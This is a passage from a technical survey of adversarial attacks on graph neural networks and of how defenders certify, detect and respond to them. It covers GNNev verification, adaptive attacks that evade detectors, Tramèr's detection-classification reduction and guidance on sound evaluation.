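*Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025) presents GNNev, which determines whether a harmful change exists instead of bounding its effect. GNNev represents each edge the attacker may change as a true-or-false variable and writes the GNN's calculations as constraints on these variables. A final constraint requires some other class to score at least as high as the predicted one. If the solver proves that no assignment satisfies all the constraints, the prediction is robust. If it finds such an assignment, the assignment describes a graph on which the label could change.

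For a flagged node, the solution gives the investigator specific edges to check. On the attacked version of account $v$, it would identify the payments to $c$ and $d$, which together change the label when removed. This result doesn't prove that the attacker made those payments, because on the clean graph the solution would identify the edges to $a$ and $b$ in the same way.

GNNev saves time by starting at the last layer of the GNN, using precomputed ranges for that layer's inputs. If the constraints contradict each other, it stops. If not, it adds the previous layer, which brings in more of the neighbourhood. Verification can therefore finish early for robust predictions, but non-robust ones require the full calculation.

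In one experiment, the attacker could only delete edges. A defender needs the same certificate against deletions on the observed graph if the attacker could only add edges. The table shows the share of nodes that GNNev did not certify for a three-layer GNN that sums the representations of each node's neighbours.

| Deletions allowed | Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1% | 4.6% |
| 2 | 11.2% | 7.0% |
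| 5 | 16.6% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 16.9% | 9.7% |
| 50 | 16.9% | 10.0% |

This experiment compared the predicted class with only one other class, to match an older tool, although Cora has seven classes and Citeseer six. The false positive rates would be higher if the predicted class were compared with all the others.

The rates barely rise after five deletions. Most nodes have few nearby edges, so the attacker soon runs out of useful ones to delete, though a separate limit on deletions per node could have the same effect. If this pattern also holds when the defender checks every class, a payment network's defender who is worried only about added payments could choose a budget of 50 instead of five with few extra false alarms. The defender then wouldn't need to guess the attacker's budget precisely.

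Covering deleted edges is harder because the defender has to consider every edge that might once have existed, and Cora, for example, has about 3.7 million pairs of nodes. GNNev therefore takes a list of candidate edges from the user and is exact only for that list. In the node-classification experiments on added edges, this list contained one randomly chosen missing edge per node. A social network that keeps a record of unfollows could use the recorded edges as its list, which would cover real deletions without considering millions that could not have happened.

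On Cora, verification took an average of five to eight seconds per node. At five seconds each, checking the 153,000 wallets in the earlier example would take about nine days on one processor core. Some wallets would take much longer, because verification time rises quickly with the number of edges to consider. On two fraud datasets, Amazon and Yelp, Liu and colleagues tested only nodes with at most 200 other nodes within three steps, which excludes the large hubs.

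Small feature changes made many predictions on these fraud datasets uncertifiable. Changing only the length of usernames, within a range of 1 to 10, could change the predicted label for 29.1% of the Amazon nodes tested with a GNN that averages over neighbours. A defender who allowed for this change would have to flag all of those nodes, even if every username was genuine. Changing the most sensitive single feature in the two datasets could change the label for 75.8% of the nodes tested.

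### Reducing the false alarms

In the earlier example of 153,000 wallets, even the lowest rate from Zügner and Günnemann, 9%, would produce about 13,700 false alarms. The precision would be 7% if all 1,071 attacks had succeeded. A defender using prox2 could raise the threshold to get fewer alarms. With certificates, the defender can only make the model more robust, find tighter proofs, or choose a smaller budget and accept that larger attacks may go unnoticed.

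A more practical use is to combine certificates with an ordinary detection score, flagging a node only if it has a high score and no certificate. This removes the score's false alarms on certified nodes. It still catches every successful attack within the budget that the score alone would catch, because every certified node still has its original label.

If prox2 flagged 10% of clean nodes and the defender could certify half of all clean nodes, the combined rule would flag 5% of clean nodes, assuming that being flagged and being certified were independent. The real reduction in false alarms would probably be smaller, because nodes with mixed neighbourhoods tend to have a high prox2 and no certificate. The combined rule can also miss attacks that the certificate rule alone would catch, since the attacker might keep prox2 low. The defender can guarantee missing no attacks only by flagging every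 uncertified node.

### Certifying the detector's own score

All the certificates above concern the classifier's label. A defender could also try to certify the detection score $s(v)$ by proving that no change within the budget moves it across the threshold $\tau$. For a node that the detector has already flagged, this would show that an attacker can't remove the flag by making further changes within that budget.

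For an unattacked node with a low score, the same kind of proof would have a mixed meaning. It would show that an attacker can't use the node as a decoy, but also that no attack within the budget on that node would ever trigger an alarm. A detector whose score never crossed the threshold under attack would be useless. What the defender wants to prove is that there is no graph $H$ within the budget of the clean graph for which

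$$f(H)_v \ne f(G)_v \quad \text{and} \quad s_H(v) \le \tau,$$

where $s_H(v)$ is the detection score on $H$. If no such graph exists, every successful attack within the budget triggers an alarm. This would allow a detector to have far fewer false alarms than the certificate rule, because it could ignore unattacked nodes whose labels are fragile but whose scores are normal.

Checking this condition requires a clean graph, so the defender would have to do it before deployment, for example on a verified calibration set. GNNev could handle simple scores with little adaptation. Suppose the attacker can't change features and the detector flags any node with an edge whose endpoints share no features. To avoid an alarm, the attacker can then add only edges between nodes that share a feature. The defender could give GNNev only those edges as possible additions and test whether any combination still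 changes the label. Scores such as prox2 would be harder to include because they involve logarithms of softmax outputs.

Smoothing and voting could in principle certify the detector's yes-or-no decision by treating it as another classifier. But smoothing deletes and adds edges at random, which changes the neighbourhoods that the detector examines for signs of an attack. Voting is a problem for prox2 because the score needs at least two neighbours. If a node's six edges are spread over 400 subgraphs, few or none of the subgraphs will contain two of them, so prox2 would be undefined in nearly every vote.

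## Attackers who know the detector

Nearly all the detection rates reported so far come from attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. Nettack, for example, picks the changes that most reduce the victim's margin, regardless of their effect on prox2. A detector that catches those changes may rely on a pattern that the attacker could avoid without weakening the attack much.

Researchers first learned from work on images that attackers who know a detector can evade it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner re-examined ten detectors and concluded that adversarial images need not have the properties once thought intrinsic to them. Many of the detectors failed even against attackers who knew nothing about them.

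### The problem an adaptive attacker solves

An adaptive attack takes the detector into account. Let $B(G)$ be the set of graphs within the attacker's budget of the clean graph $G$, and let $m_v(H)$ be the margin of node $v$'s original class on graph $H$. The attacker wants to solve

$$\min_{H \in B(G)} m_v(H) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_H(v) \le \tau.$$

If the minimum is negative, some permitted change flips the label without triggering an alarm. A fixed attack solves the problem without the detector constraint, and the experimenter then checks whether the resulting graph satisfies it. If that graph doesn't, another graph within the budget might still satisfy the constraint.

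In the payment example, suppose the defender flags any account with a prox2 above 0.2. The holder of $v$ can pay ordinary accounts like $c$ and $d$, and also mixed accounts, which have two ordinary signs and one suspicious sign.

| Added payments | Probability of "suspicious" | prox2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two to ordinary accounts | 0.21 | 0.32 | Label flips, alarm |
| One to each kind | 0.34 | 0.27 | Label flips, alarm |
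| Two to mixed accounts | 0.50 | 0.18 | Tie, no alarm |
| Three to mixed accounts | 0.36 | 0.16 | Label flips, no alarm |

The detector catches an attacker who can make two payments but not one who can make three. A test with a fixed attack would not reveal this failure, because three payments to ordinary accounts give a prox2 of 0.24 and trigger the alarm. Mixed accounts are less suspicious because their outputs are closer to those of $a$ and $b$, but each adds only half as much net evidence for "ordinary" as an ordinary account does.

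On a real graph, nobody can try every combination of changes, so attackers and experimenters use approximate searches. If a search finds a graph that flips the label without raising an alarm, the detector has failed for that node. If it finds nothing, the detector may be robust or the search may be poor.

### What the attacker knows

An attacker who knows only the method can build a similar detector and try to lower the score it gives, but has to guess how low the score must be. In the example, this attacker might stop too soon or make unnecessary payments. An attacker who also knows the threshold can stop once the score is just below it and use the rest of the budget on the margin. An attacker who has the full model, including the weights of the classifier and the detector, can calculate how each change affects both.

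A defender can keep the threshold secret for a while, but an attacker with many accounts can learn roughly where it lies by watching which ones the defender blocks. Tests that give the attacker full knowledge measure the worst case, so they can overstate the risk from an ordinary criminal, who is unlikely to have the weights.

An attack labelled "adaptive" may not use any knowledge of the detector. *Feature-Context Consistency* describes relation camouflage as adaptive, but that attack always links to the ten accounts with the most neighbours, regardless of how this affects the detector's score.

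### Seven defences against attacks designed for them

In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues sorted 49 published defences into categories and picked seven, usually the most cited in each, before running any experiments. None of the seven flags victim nodes. Jaccard-GCN and GNNGuard come closest to detection, because they filter out edges between nodes with dissimilar features. SVD-GCN replaces the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation, and ProGNN learns a new graph. The other three, RGCN, GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC, change the model or its training.

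Mujkanovic and colleagues compared two kinds of attack on each defence. They designed the non-adaptive attack against an ordinary GCN and applied the resulting graph to the defence. They designed the adaptive attack for the defence itself, with full knowledge of it. They tested evasion and poisoning on Cora-ML and Citeseer, attacking both the whole test set and single nodes. Attacks on the whole test set could change up to 15% of all edges, and attacks on a single node could change up to twice as many edges as the node had neighbours. They first tuned the defences for robustness, so poor default settings can't explain the results.

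Adaptive attacks lowered the robustness scores by 40% on average. Almost half the defences did worse than an undefended GCN, and most of the others were about as robust as one.

Results vary widely around the average. Li and colleagues, who developed GOOD-AT, used the same collection of attacked graphs on Cora. The table gives their evasion results on the scale used earlier, where 0 matches the accuracy of a model that ignores edges and 0.61 means that a GCN lost no accuracy.

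| Defence | Attack designed for a GCN | Attack designed for this defence |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| GNNGuard | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| SVD-GCN | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| RGCN | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| GRAND | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Soft-Median-GDC | 0.44 | 0.42 |

An undefended GCN scored 0.34 against the attack designed for it, so the Jaccard filter kept only a small part of its advantage over the undefended model. The attack designed for GNNGuard lowered Jaccard-GCN to 0.34 too, removing the rest of that advantage. Both defences filter edges by feature similarity, which probably explains why an attack on one works on the other.

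SVD-GCN looked robust under weak tests. Nettack mostly changed edges that the defence's low-rank approximation removed, and ordinary gradient attacks failed because the gradients were unstable. Mujkanovic and colleagues instead searched for attacks using an approximation of the defence with more stable gradients, then tested the resulting graphs on the real defence. On Cora-ML, changing 2% of the edges reduced SVD-GCN's accuracy to below 24%. The first working attack took about three days to develop, compared with half an hour for Jaccard-GCN.

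The successful attacks also differed from each other. Links to nodes with many neighbours worked particularly well against SVD-GCN, while deleting edges was unusually effective against GNNGuard, GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC. A detector trained on one attack may therefore miss others, as when a detector that looks only for added edges misses a deletion.

The 40% figure is not an estimate for detectors, because an attacker facing one of these defences only has to change the prediction, whereas an attacker facing a detector must also keep the detection score low. The result for similarity filters applies to detectors more directly. An edge detector can use the same similarity score, so an attacker who adds only edges above the threshold evades both the filter and the detector.

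### Adaptive tests of GOOD-AT

GOOD-AT removes the edges that its trained detectors flag, then runs a fixed GCN. Li and colleagues attacked it with two versions of PGD that had access to the detectors. The resampling version works out which edges to change without using the detectors, then discards any change that a detector flags and draws another until it has used its whole budget of edge changes. The penalty version adds the detectors' average output to the loss that the attack minimises. The table gives accuracy on Cora for three budgets, each expressed as a share of all edges.

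| | 3% | 9% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, ordinary PGD | 78.3% | 72.2% | 66.4% |
| GOOD-AT, ordinary PGD | 84.3% | 82.7% | 81.6% |
| GOOD-AT, penalty version | 82.9% | 80.5% | 78.6% |
| GOOD-AT, resampling version | 82.6% | 79.4% | 76.5% |

At the largest budget, the stronger adaptive attack lowered GOOD-AT's accuracy by about five percentage points. GOOD-AT was still ten points more accurate than the GCN was under ordinary PGD. The detectors don't flag the resampled edges, so GOOD-AT works like a plain GCN on the attacked graph. It keeps an advantage because it limits the attacker to less harmful edges.

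These results are encouraging, but the test was fairly weak. Both attacks are variants of PGD on the whole graph, so attacks on single victims remain untested. The resampling attack optimises edges that it must later discard. The penalty attack should be able to avoid this, yet it did less damage, which suggests it was poorly tuned. A better search would probably lower the accuracy further.

The size of the drop is also uncertain. As noted earlier, two of the paper's tables list different figures (81.6% and 76.8%) for what appears to be the same ordinary attack, and that difference is almost as large as the effect of the adaptive attack.

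### Adaptive tests of CB-RBM

CB-RBM flags accounts whose features don't fit their neighbours' features. In *Feature-Context Consistency*, Bayram and Cordy gave an attacker access to the detector's gradients. The attacker started from real phishing wallets and banned users, and adjusted each account's features and context vector together over 50 steps, changing each entry by at most $\epsilon$.

On Ethereum, CB-RBM's AUROC fell from 0.90 at $\epsilon = 0.01$ to 0.66 at $\epsilon = 0.5$. On Reddit, it was 0.42 at $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 0.07 at $\epsilon = 0.5$. Much of the weakness on Reddit existed before the attack, when the AUROC on unaltered banned users was only 0.54.

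An AUROC of 0.07 means that an attacked account looks more legitimate than a legitimate one in 93% of comparisons. The attacker has gone much further than evasion requires. A two-sided detector could flag unusually good matches between features and context, but an attacker who expected this could stop within the normal range.

The true positive rate (TPR) at a fixed threshold is more useful to an operator. In a separate experiment on Ethereum, Bayram and Cordy report the score described earlier, which combines the TPR with false alarms after drift. CB-RBM scored 0.95 on isolated injection and 0.33 under the gradient attack. With about 5% false alarms, a score of 0.33 implies that it caught roughly a third of the attacked accounts.

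This test gives the attacker too much power. A real attacker can change the context vector only by choosing neighbours, and there may be no set of accounts whose average gives the desired vector. The test also doesn't require the account to remain useful for fraud after its features change. It therefore shows that the score is sensitive to small changes, but not how many edges a real attacker would need.

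The context-mixing test is closer to what an attacker could do by choosing neighbours. It replaces a growing share of a context that reveals the account with the context that hides it best. The threshold stays set for a nominal false positive rate of 5%.

| Share of camouflaging context | TPR on Ethereum | TPR on Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 63% |
| 1 | 4% | 11% |

Detection falls below 50% once camouflage makes up more than about 56% of a node's context on Ethereum and 58% on Reddit. On Ethereum, the camouflage is the average context of legitimate wallets. Because context is an average over neighbours, a phishing wallet with ten existing partners would need about 13 more whose features average out to that legitimate context.

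The Reddit figure means something different because the context that banned users already have is their best camouflage. The test mixes in the average legitimate context, which makes them easier to detect. Established banned users are already at the bottom of the table, where CB-RBM catches 11%, so they don't have to do anything to hide.

### What hiding costs the attacker

To change a GCN's prediction, an attacker usually needs neighbours that provide evidence for another class. Those same neighbours raise a homophily-based anomaly score. To stay below the threshold, the attacker has to choose less useful edges or less extreme features, as the holder of $v$ did by paying mixed accounts.

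*Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022) analyses this conflict for injected nodes. It first proves that injecting nodes can damage an undefended linear GNN at least as much as changing existing edges, with the same or a smaller budget. Where an edge attack would connect $u$ to $v$, the attacker can instead inject a node between them, choose its features to produce the same effect on $u$, and then optimise those features to do more damage. The comparison somewhat favours injection because it counts an injected node with two edges as one change.

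This extra freedom also makes the attack easier to detect. In the setting they analyse, every optimisation step either lowers the similarity between the injected node and its target or leaves it unchanged. They measure homophily at node $u$ by the cosine similarity between its features and a weighted sum of its neighbours' features:

$$h_u = \cos(r_u, X_u), \qquad r_u = \sum_{j \in N(u)} \frac{X_j}{\sqrt{d_j d_u}},$$

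where $X_u$ is the feature vector of $u$ and $d_u$ is its number of neighbours. A defence that removes low-similarity edges can then make injection less harmful than an edge attack. Their proof assumes that a node's features reveal its class exactly and that the defender knows the lowest similarity of any genuine edge. Real graphs are less convenient, because some genuine citations connect papers with almost no words in common.

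Chen and colleagues then changed the attack to preserve homophily. If $L$ is the attack loss, which is lower when the attack does more damage, and $C$ is the average homophily of the injected nodes, their attacker minimises

$$L - \lambda C.$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to looking ordinary. In tests on six benchmarks with 38 defended models, the attack reportedly could break homophily-based defences and did significantly better than earlier injection attacks. The attacker didn't know the target model's architecture or weights, so general knowledge of how the defences worked was enough.

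The objective also limits how much strength the attacker gives up. Let $H_0$ be the best attack without the homophily term and $H_\lambda$ the best attack with it. Since $H_\lambda$ minimises $L - \lambda C$,

$$0 \le L(H_\lambda) - L(H_0) \le \lambda\,[\,C(H_\lambda) - C(H_0)\,].$$

The attack's strength falls by at most $\lambda$ times the gain in homophily, and therefore by at most $2\lambda$, because cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1. This bound holds for exact solutions, which real attacks only approximate. Strength here means the attack loss rather than the number of flipped labels.

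In the GOOD-AT experiment, ordinary PGD lowered the GCN's accuracy by about 19 percentage points at the 15% budget, assuming clean accuracy was about 85%, as another of the paper's tables suggests. The resampled attack, which the detectors didn't flag, lowered it by about nine. Evading the detectors therefore roughly halved the damage, though a better search would probably find a more damaging attack that also evades them. A nine-point loss is still substantial, although Li and colleagues describe adaptive attacks as ineffective against a plain GCN.

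Li and colleagues found that the attack weakened less in a poisoning experiment. Metattack normally places nearly all its changes around training nodes, so defenders can easily counter it by training on other nodes. When the researchers made the attack spread its changes evenly, a GCN's accuracy at a 20% budget was 66.8%, compared with 60.3% under the usual attack.

From these results, they propose a general trade-off as an unproven hypothesis: the more damage an attack does, the more its edges differ from the graph's normal edges, and the easier they are for an ideal detector to find. The trade-off is plausible when a detector measures something the attack needs, such as contrary evidence from neighbours. It fails when an attacker already looks normal, as Reddit's banned users do under CB-RBM.

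*Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) gives another example, from whole-graph classification. The injected nodes were real users from other graphs, and the attack didn't optimise their features. Although the attack didn't try to preserve homophily, no attacked test graph had a homophily score below the range in the training graphs, so a filter set to that range would have flagged nothing. Injection attacks published in 2025 still try to make added nodes look ordinary.

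The effort needed to hide also depends on the threshold. In the payment example, lowering the threshold from 0.2 to 0.15 would force the holder of $v$ to make four payments instead of three. But a lower threshold also flags more honest accounts with mixed neighbours. In a graph where such accounts are common, making evasion even slightly harder may cause many false alarms.

### Is detection easier than classification?

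Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detection has only a limited advantage over classification, even though the defender only has to notice that something is wrong, without working out the right label.

He treats the classifier and detector as one system that either gives a label or rejects the input. The system is robust at distance $\epsilon$ for a clean input if it labels that input correctly and, for every input within $\epsilon$, either gives the correct label or rejects. From such a system, Tramèr constructs a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$:

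1. Run the system. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects, search within $\epsilon/2$ for an input that it accepts, and use the label it gives there. If there is none, choose a label at random.

Suppose the attacker moves the input by at most $\epsilon/2$. The search can always succeed, because the clean input is within $\epsilon/2$ of the perturbed one and the system accepts it. The search might find a different accepted input, but that input is at most $\epsilon/2 + \epsilon/2 = \epsilon$ from the clean one. The system is robust at that distance, so it must label that input correctly.

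The construction needs no more training data, but the search in step 2 is generally infeasible for images, so the theorem doesn't provide a practical classifier. Tramèr uses the theorem to check whether claims about detectors are plausible. Evidence suggests that lack of data limits robust classifiers more than lack of computing power does, so a detector that implies a far better classifier, even a slow one, deserves suspicion.

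Of 14 published image detectors examined in one study, 12 implied classifiers far more robust than the best known. One detector had a claimed robust accuracy of 75% at a given distance, while the best classifier achieved only 30% at half that distance. The main reason was that most of these detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks.

The reverse theorem turns a classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$ into a detector that is robust at $\epsilon$. The detector rejects an input if any input within $\epsilon/2$ of it gets a different label. This is the alarm rule from the section on certificates, so that rule gains the theorem's guarantee. For example, suppose the model labels a node correctly on every graph within five edge changes of the clean one. A rule that flags predictions it can't certify against five edge changes will then catch any wrong label caused by up to ten edge changes.

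### Applying the reduction to edge changes

Tramèr tests his argument only on images, but the proof works for any metric, a measure of distance that is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality. The number of edges on which two graphs differ is a metric. A detector robust to four edge changes around a node therefore implies that a classifier robust to two exists. A detector robust to five changes also guarantees a classifier robust to only two, because the number of changed edges must be whole.

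Some realistic budgets don't fit this construction. In the payment example, the attacker can only add edges, but the construction has to delete edges to search for the clean graph, and it may delete an old payment along with a new one. The detector must then withstand deletions that no real attacker could make, so a detector robust only to additions doesn't imply a robust classifier. Nettack's usual budget doesn't fit either, because it depends on the victim's original number of neighbours. Tramèr notes a similar limit for adversarial patches on images, whose usual measure of size violates the triangle inequality.

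The search is sometimes easier on graphs. Cora has about 6.7 trillion ways to choose two edges to change, but only 3.7 million if both must touch the victim node. The construction would be slow but possible for small direct attacks.

Graphs also have a baseline that images lack, because a classifier that ignores edges is completely robust to edge changes. The scores from Li and colleagues imply that such a classifier is about 60% accurate on Cora. A detection claim is surprising only if it implies a classifier that beats this baseline.

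Tramèr estimates robust accuracy with detection as at least one minus the sum of the false positive rate, the share of attacks missed and the classifier's ordinary error rate. On Cora, the prox1 and prox2 detector has a false positive rate of up to 15% and misses 20.5% of attacks, and the classifier's error rate is about 13%, which gives a robust accuracy of roughly 52%. The detector passes the plausibility check mainly because this figure is modest. The estimate is pessimistic because it can count the same node more than once, but it also assumes, unrealistically, that the detector would catch the worst possible attack as often as it catches Nettack.

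### What a credible test must report

A test should count the targets for which the attack both changes the label and avoids an alarm. Suppose an attack flips 80 of 100 labels and keeps 50 of the 100 scores below the threshold. It could have done both for anywhere from 30 to 50 targets, so the two separate rates don't determine the joint rate. The test should report the joint rate for each attack budget, at a threshold the defender set beforehand for a stated false positive rate. AUROC can't replace it, because an attacker only needs to stay below the threshold in use.

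The paper should also state whether the attacker knows the method, the threshold or the full model, and which edges, features and nodes the attacker can change. If the defender recalculates the threshold on the observed graph, the paper should test the attack against the recalculated threshold. It should report results for nodes with few and many neighbours in separate rows, because Mujkanovic and colleagues found that the budget needed to flip a single node is usually proportional to its number of neighbours.

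Testing a detector requires more than one attack. In one evaluation, the most effective attack on single nodes was a search that tried every possible edge change, made the best one and repeated. It doesn't use gradients, so unstable gradients can't make it fail. For each budget, the experimenter should keep the strongest attack found, even if it uses less than the full budget. They may simplify parts of the detector during the search, but must test the final graph on the complete detector. If attacks rarely succeed even with a very large budget, the experimenter should check the search itself.

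Evaluators should also run the same attack, without the detection constraint, against the unprotected GNN. The difference between the two success rates measures how much having to avoid detection reduces the attack's success. Comparing the protected GNN with a classifier that ignores edges shows whether the whole system is worth using.

Mujkanovic and colleagues also published their attacked graphs as a minimum test for new defences. Failing the test is enough to reject a claim of robustness, but passing it is much weaker evidence that a defence is robust. SVD-GCN, for example, would partly pass if the collection left out the graphs designed to attack it, which reduce its score almost to zero.

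## Acting on an alarm and testing the whole system

Even with a detector that is hard to evade, the defender must still decide how to respond to an alarm. They can withhold the prediction, send the case to a person, classify the node from its features alone, remove the suspicious edges, or give the node a different neighbourhood. The best choice depends on what the attacker changed and how much the response harms nodes that nobody attacked.

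### What can follow an alarm

Withholding a prediction makes sense when a delay does less harm than an error, as when a bank holds a large payment overnight. But attackers can exploit this by triggering the alarm with payments to an honest account. Human review helps if the reviewer has evidence from outside the graph, such as identity documents, but a reviewer can handle only a limited number of cases.

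Automatic responses work only if some part of the data is intact. In the running example, removing the payments to $c$ and $d$ restores account $v$'s original label, but removing the payment to $a$ by mistake makes the model more confident in the wrong label. Edge removal therefore needs a detector that identifies the adversarial edges as well as the attacked nodes. Features alone can't determine $v$'s label, because the account's own record is neutral.

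Features are also unreliable if the attacker changed them. In *Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning*, Lei, Yi and colleagues (2025) studied graphs whose nodes carry text, such as abstracts or user profiles. Models that withstood changed edges tended to fail when the attacker rewrote the text, and vice versa.

Their own system, SFT-auto, matches the response to the type of alarm. It is a language model fine-tuned on ordinary nodes, on nodes with text from another class (labelled as attacked), and on nodes with no text of their own. If it detects altered text, it ignores that text and classifies the node from its neighbours. If a node's text has a cosine similarity below 0.5 with more than half of its neighbours, SFT-auto keeps the text and drops the dissimilar neighbours. This second rule is crude, because an attacker can give a node as many dissimilar neighbours as similar ones without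 triggering it.

### Node copying

The method in *Node Copying for Protection Against Graph Neural Network Topology Attacks* tests how the GCN would classify a flagged node in other parts of the graph:

1. Train a GCN on the observed graph.
2. Train a graph variational autoencoder, which summarises each node's features and connections as a short vector called an embedding.
3. For a flagged node $v$, find the ten nodes with the closest embeddings.
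4. Copy $v$'s features onto one of these nodes, replacing its own, and record the trained GCN's output there. Do this separately for each of the ten.
5. Average the ten outputs and choose the most probable class.

If one of the ten nodes belongs to $v$'s true class, its neighbours should support the right label. If it belongs to another class, $v$'s features conflict with the neighbours and the output should be less confident. Averaging gives these less confident outputs less influence than a majority vote would. With outputs of (0.9, 0.1), (0.45, 0.55) and (0.45, 0.55), a majority vote picks the second class, but the average is (0.6, 0.4), which favours the first. Averaging did better than voting in seven of eight comparisons, but never by much more than a percentage point.

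The experiments used DICE to replace half or three quarters of the edges of 50 target nodes. The table gives accuracy on those targets with ten labelled nodes per class.

| | Edges replaced | GCN | Node copying | Features alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 50% | 51.2% | 56.2% | 48.9% |
| Citeseer | 50% | 42.2% | 50.3% | 39.4% |
| Pubmed | 50% | 51.7% | 63.3% | 65.8% |
| Cora | 75% | 38.8% | 39.3% | not reported |
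| Citeseer | 75% | 29.0% | 40.2% | not reported |

The paper's introduction claims an improvement of 10–15 percent, but the gain reached ten percentage points in only three of the nine settings tested. Ignoring the graph worked better than copying on Pubmed, and it probably would have on Cora too under the stronger attack. DICE doesn't change features, so the feature-only classifier should still be right about 49 percent of the time on Cora.

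Using the ten similar nodes' predictions, without copying any features, gave 44% on Cora under the weaker attack and 21% under the stronger one. Both results are worse than leaving the GCN's predictions unchanged. The autoencoder also learns from the attacked graph, so the false edges probably affect which nodes it treats as similar.

The method assumes that the defender already knows which nodes are attacked, that there are few of them, and that none is a training node. The paper suggests finding them with the detector by Zhang and colleagues. But in the later retest, that detector's KL score did only slightly better than chance against a version of DICE that attacked the whole graph. The paper also states, without giving figures, that copying usually leaves an unattacked node's label unchanged.

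*Node Copying* (Regol, Pal and colleagues, 2022) reverses the operation. The node keeps its position and features but receives the edges of a randomly chosen similar node. Repeating this across the graph produces many plausible graphs, and sampling time grows only linearly with the number of nodes. In an undirected graph, the procedure keeps an edge if either endpoint still lists it. Replacing only $v$'s list would therefore leave the attacker's edges in place, because $c$ and $d$ would still list $v$.

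### When a response breaks even

Suppose a GNN labels 1,000 nodes, of which 50 are attacked. It misclassifies all 50 and is right on 85% of the rest. A detector with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10% flags 40 attacked nodes and 95 unattacked ones. The defender relabels all 135 with a feature-only classifier that is right 60% of the time.

| | Flagged | Correct before | Correct after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
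| Attacked | 40 | 0 | 24 | +24 |
| Unattacked | 95 | 80.75 | 57 | −23.75 |
| Total | 135 | 80.75 | 81 | +0.25 |

Overall accuracy stays at about 80.8%, so the false alarms cancel almost all of the benefit. Without an attack, the same system would lower accuracy from 85% to 82.5%.

More generally, let $\pi$ be the share of nodes attacked, $q$ the accuracy of the feature-only classifier and $r$ the GNN's accuracy on flagged unattacked nodes. Relabelling improves overall accuracy if

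$$\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}\,q > (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}\,(r-q).$$

With the other numbers fixed, the break-even FPR is 10.1%. An FPR of 5% would give a net gain of about 12 labels. But if only 1% of nodes were attacked, a 10% FPR would give a net loss of about 20 labels. The response would then be worthwhile only if correcting an attacked node were worth at least five times as much as keeping an unattacked one correct, which could easily be true in money-laundering detection.

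The example assumes that the GNN is as accurate on flagged unattacked nodes as on other unattacked nodes. This is unlikely for scores such as prox2, which flag nodes with mixed neighbourhoods. The GNN probably makes more mistakes on those nodes, so relabelling them does less harm. The feature-only classifier may also be less accurate on them, for example if a paper combines the vocabulary of two fields.

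| GNN accuracy on flagged unattacked nodes | Feature-only accuracy on them | Net change in correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | −9.25 |
| 85% | 60% | +0.25 |
| 70% | 60% | +14.5 |
| 60% | 60% | +24 |
| 70% | 45% | +0.25 |

Only the difference between the two accuracies matters, and a defender can measure it on verified unattacked nodes before deployment.

The example also assumes that every attack succeeds. If ten of the 50 attacks failed and the detector flagged eight of those, relabelling would replace eight correct labels along with 32 wrong ones. The gain on attacked nodes would fall from 24 to 16, and the system would lose about eight correct labels overall.

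Node copying has a similar problem. In its experiments, the GCN still classified half of the Cora targets correctly after the weaker attack. Copying raised accuracy by five percentage points, which is only two extra correct labels among 40 flagged nodes. An accuracy drop of slightly more than two points on the 95 false alarms would cancel this gain.

Withholding all 135 predictions would raise accuracy on the remaining nodes to 84%, but would also discard about 81 correct labels. A reviewer who was always right would correct about 54 errors among the 135 flagged nodes, compared with 26 among 135 nodes chosen at random. The detector can therefore help choose which nodes to review even when automatic relabelling achieves nothing.

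### How test design changes the results

Most tests of targeted attacks follow Nettack's selection of 40 correctly classified nodes: the ten with the highest margins, the ten with the lowest, and 20 at random. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) argue that this leaves out too many well-connected nodes. They ran more than 453,000 experiments with seven attacks on six graphs, using 50 targets that included the ten nodes with the most neighbours and the ten with the fewest. This choice of targets lowered the attacks' success rate by about ten percentage points on average.

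The next table shows how often three of the strongest attacks changed the label, averaged over four undefended GNNs.

| Target's neighbours | Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 84% |
| 5 | 61% | 47% |
| 10 | 31% | 35% |
| 14 | 6% | 0% |

Part of this pattern comes from the attack budget. Ngo and colleagues allowed at most five changes per target, which can double the number of neighbours for a node that has five but increase it by only about a third for a node that has 14. Nettack's usual budget grows with the number of neighbours, so it would probably produce a smaller difference.

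Neither Ngo and colleagues nor Lei and colleagues compare detectors of attacked nodes. Ngo and colleagues list both detection papers by Zhang and colleagues but test neither. Lei and colleagues compare SFT-auto's detection of altered text only with a GCN version of the same system. Both papers' results still matter for detection because they show how strongly the choice of targets and models affects the attacks a detector would face.

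Suppose a detector catches 50% of victims with few neighbours and 90% of those with many. A test with equal numbers of each would give a TPR of 70%. If four fifths of real victims had few neighbours, the actual TPR would be only 58%.

Testing on equal numbers of attacked and unattacked nodes also distorts the results. On such a test, the detector in the break-even example would have an accuracy of 85%, compared with 50% for a detector that never raises an alarm. With 5% of nodes attacked, the first would have an accuracy of 89.5% and the second 95%. A balanced test also inflates the share of alarms that are correct, as in the earlier examples.

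Failed attacks make the TPR harder to interpret. In the new benchmark's test of a GCN on Cora, Nettack flipped only 30% of the labels when it changed one edge after training. If an experimenter counted all the targets as attacked, a detector with a TPR of 60% might have caught every flipped label or none of them. Counting failed attacks is reasonable if the aim is to find attackers, but the defender also needs the TPR for successful attacks alone.

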